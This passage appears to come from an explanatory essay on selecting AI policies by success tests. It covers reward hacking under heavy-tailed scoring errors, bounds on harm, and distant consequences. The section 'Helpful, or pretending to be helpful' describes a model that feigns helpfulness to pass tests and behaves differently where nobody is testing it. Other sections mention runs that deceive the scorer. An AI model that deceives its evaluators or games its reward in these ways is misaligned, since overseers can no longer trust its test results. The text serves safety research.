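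A third option is to train the scoring model to give low scores when its estimates are uncertain. With such a model, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty raised the trained model's win rate from 36.0% to 40.8%, but also raised the KL divergence from 11.6 to 114. Cautious scoring can reduce reward hacking that the designers anticipated, but not harms that the score doesn't measure.

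### Scores with heavy-tailed errors

Many tests accept a run when its score exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues treat the score as true quality plus an error independent of quality, and study how the average quality of accepted runs changes as the threshold rises. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, this average grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has much lighter tails, it returns to the base policy's average.

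The next table shows this for quality that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, under two error distributions. In the first, the error follows the same distribution as quality. In the second, the error exceeds x in a fraction 1/x² of runs, for every x above 1.

| Share of runs accepted | Divergence from base policy (nats) | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
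|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 50 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 3.5 | 0.002 |

When scoring errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually combines high quality with a favourable error, but when they are heavy-tailed, it almost always comes from one enormous error on a run of ordinary quality. In the heavy-tailed case, being more selective moves the policy further from the base policy while improving quality less and less.

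Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of any harm by at most one divided by the base policy's success rate. The result about average quality requires a further assumption, that the score's errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think real scores violate. If the largest errors come from runs that deceive the scorer, average quality could fall below the base policy's.

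Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to see which case applies in practice. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model, which suggests light tails. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The evidence is reassuring but indirect, because they measured the scores and not the errors. Future scoring methods may also behave differently. Designers can avoid the problem by capping the score or setting a modest threshold, but they would then accept more mediocre runs.

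### Helpful, or pretending to be helpful

Even when every accepted output is good, what produced it can be dangerous. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider a language model as a predictor of text by many possible authors in *Interactions with other approaches*, part of their series *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Training the model to be helpful might amount to conditioning on "this is a very helpful AI" or equally on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both would score well.

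Suppose the assistant's base model imitates three kinds of author.

| Author | Share under base policy | Chance of passing the test | Share after conditioning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpful | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| Pretending to be helpful | 0.1% | 100% | 5% |
| Careless | 97.9% | 0.92% | 45% |

The pretender gains more than the helpful author because its goal is to pass the test. This may do no harm if the run ends with the answer, but the pretender may behave very differently if the agent goes on to act where nobody is testing it.

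The c/q bound still applies if a run includes everything the agent does afterwards. Counting every pretender as a catastrophe gives c = 0.001 and a bound of 5%, as in the table. But c is again hard to know, because the pretender's outputs look like the helpful author's until it has a reason to stop pretending. More tests of the same kind would not tell the two apart.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest choosing rewards with a clear meaning, such as whether a cat is in the camera's view. For vaguer goals, people could estimate the probability that an output has some definite property, and developers could use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If that isn't possible, a bounded reward limits how far training can move the model. These measures make the condition clearer, but they exclude or simplify goals such as general helpfulness, where the ambiguity is greatest.

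The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes eventually to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, which would address fraud as well as pretence. This work is mostly on hold, and in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* an ARC researcher admits being unable to explain how such a method would work.

### Harms that benefits normally offset

Taylor's worry about the distant consequences of ordinary actions also applies to conditioning. If the large harms and benefits of people's actions cancel out only on average, a policy that selects among those actions could keep the harms and lose the benefits.

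Suppose half of all base-policy runs eventually do 1,000 units of harm and the other half do 1,000 units of good. The net effect averages zero, but the average harm, counted separately, is 500. At q = 0.02, the upper bound on average harm is 25,000, which rules nothing out because no run does more than 1,000. In the worst case, every successful run comes from the harmful half.

That worst case can occur only if success is linked to the distant consequences. If the test only checks whether a piece of code works, there is no obvious reason for working code to have worse distant effects than broken code. About half of the successful runs would still do good, and conditioning would preserve the benefits along with the harms.

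The objection is stronger when the selection relies on good predictions of the distant future. Taylor imagines a superintelligence that can tell which ordinary actions will turn out well. A success test based on a company's profits in ten years might favour runs that benefit the company at other people's expense. Even a weak link between success and harm would matter when the effects are this large. If 60% of successful runs were harmful instead of 50%, the average result would fall from zero to a loss of 200 units per run.

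One proposed fix applies the bound only to harms that an efficient program could learn to recognise. This excludes most distant harms, because nobody can predict them, and it lets developers train a harm detector and a policy against each other. But the policy then has no guarantee against real harms that are too complicated for the detector to learn. Designers can also restrict the test to immediate results, but they then cannot select for good long-term ones. If they think even selecting on immediate results could upset the balance, Carey's analysis supports imitating the base policy without any selection, which would return the assistant to its 2% success rate.
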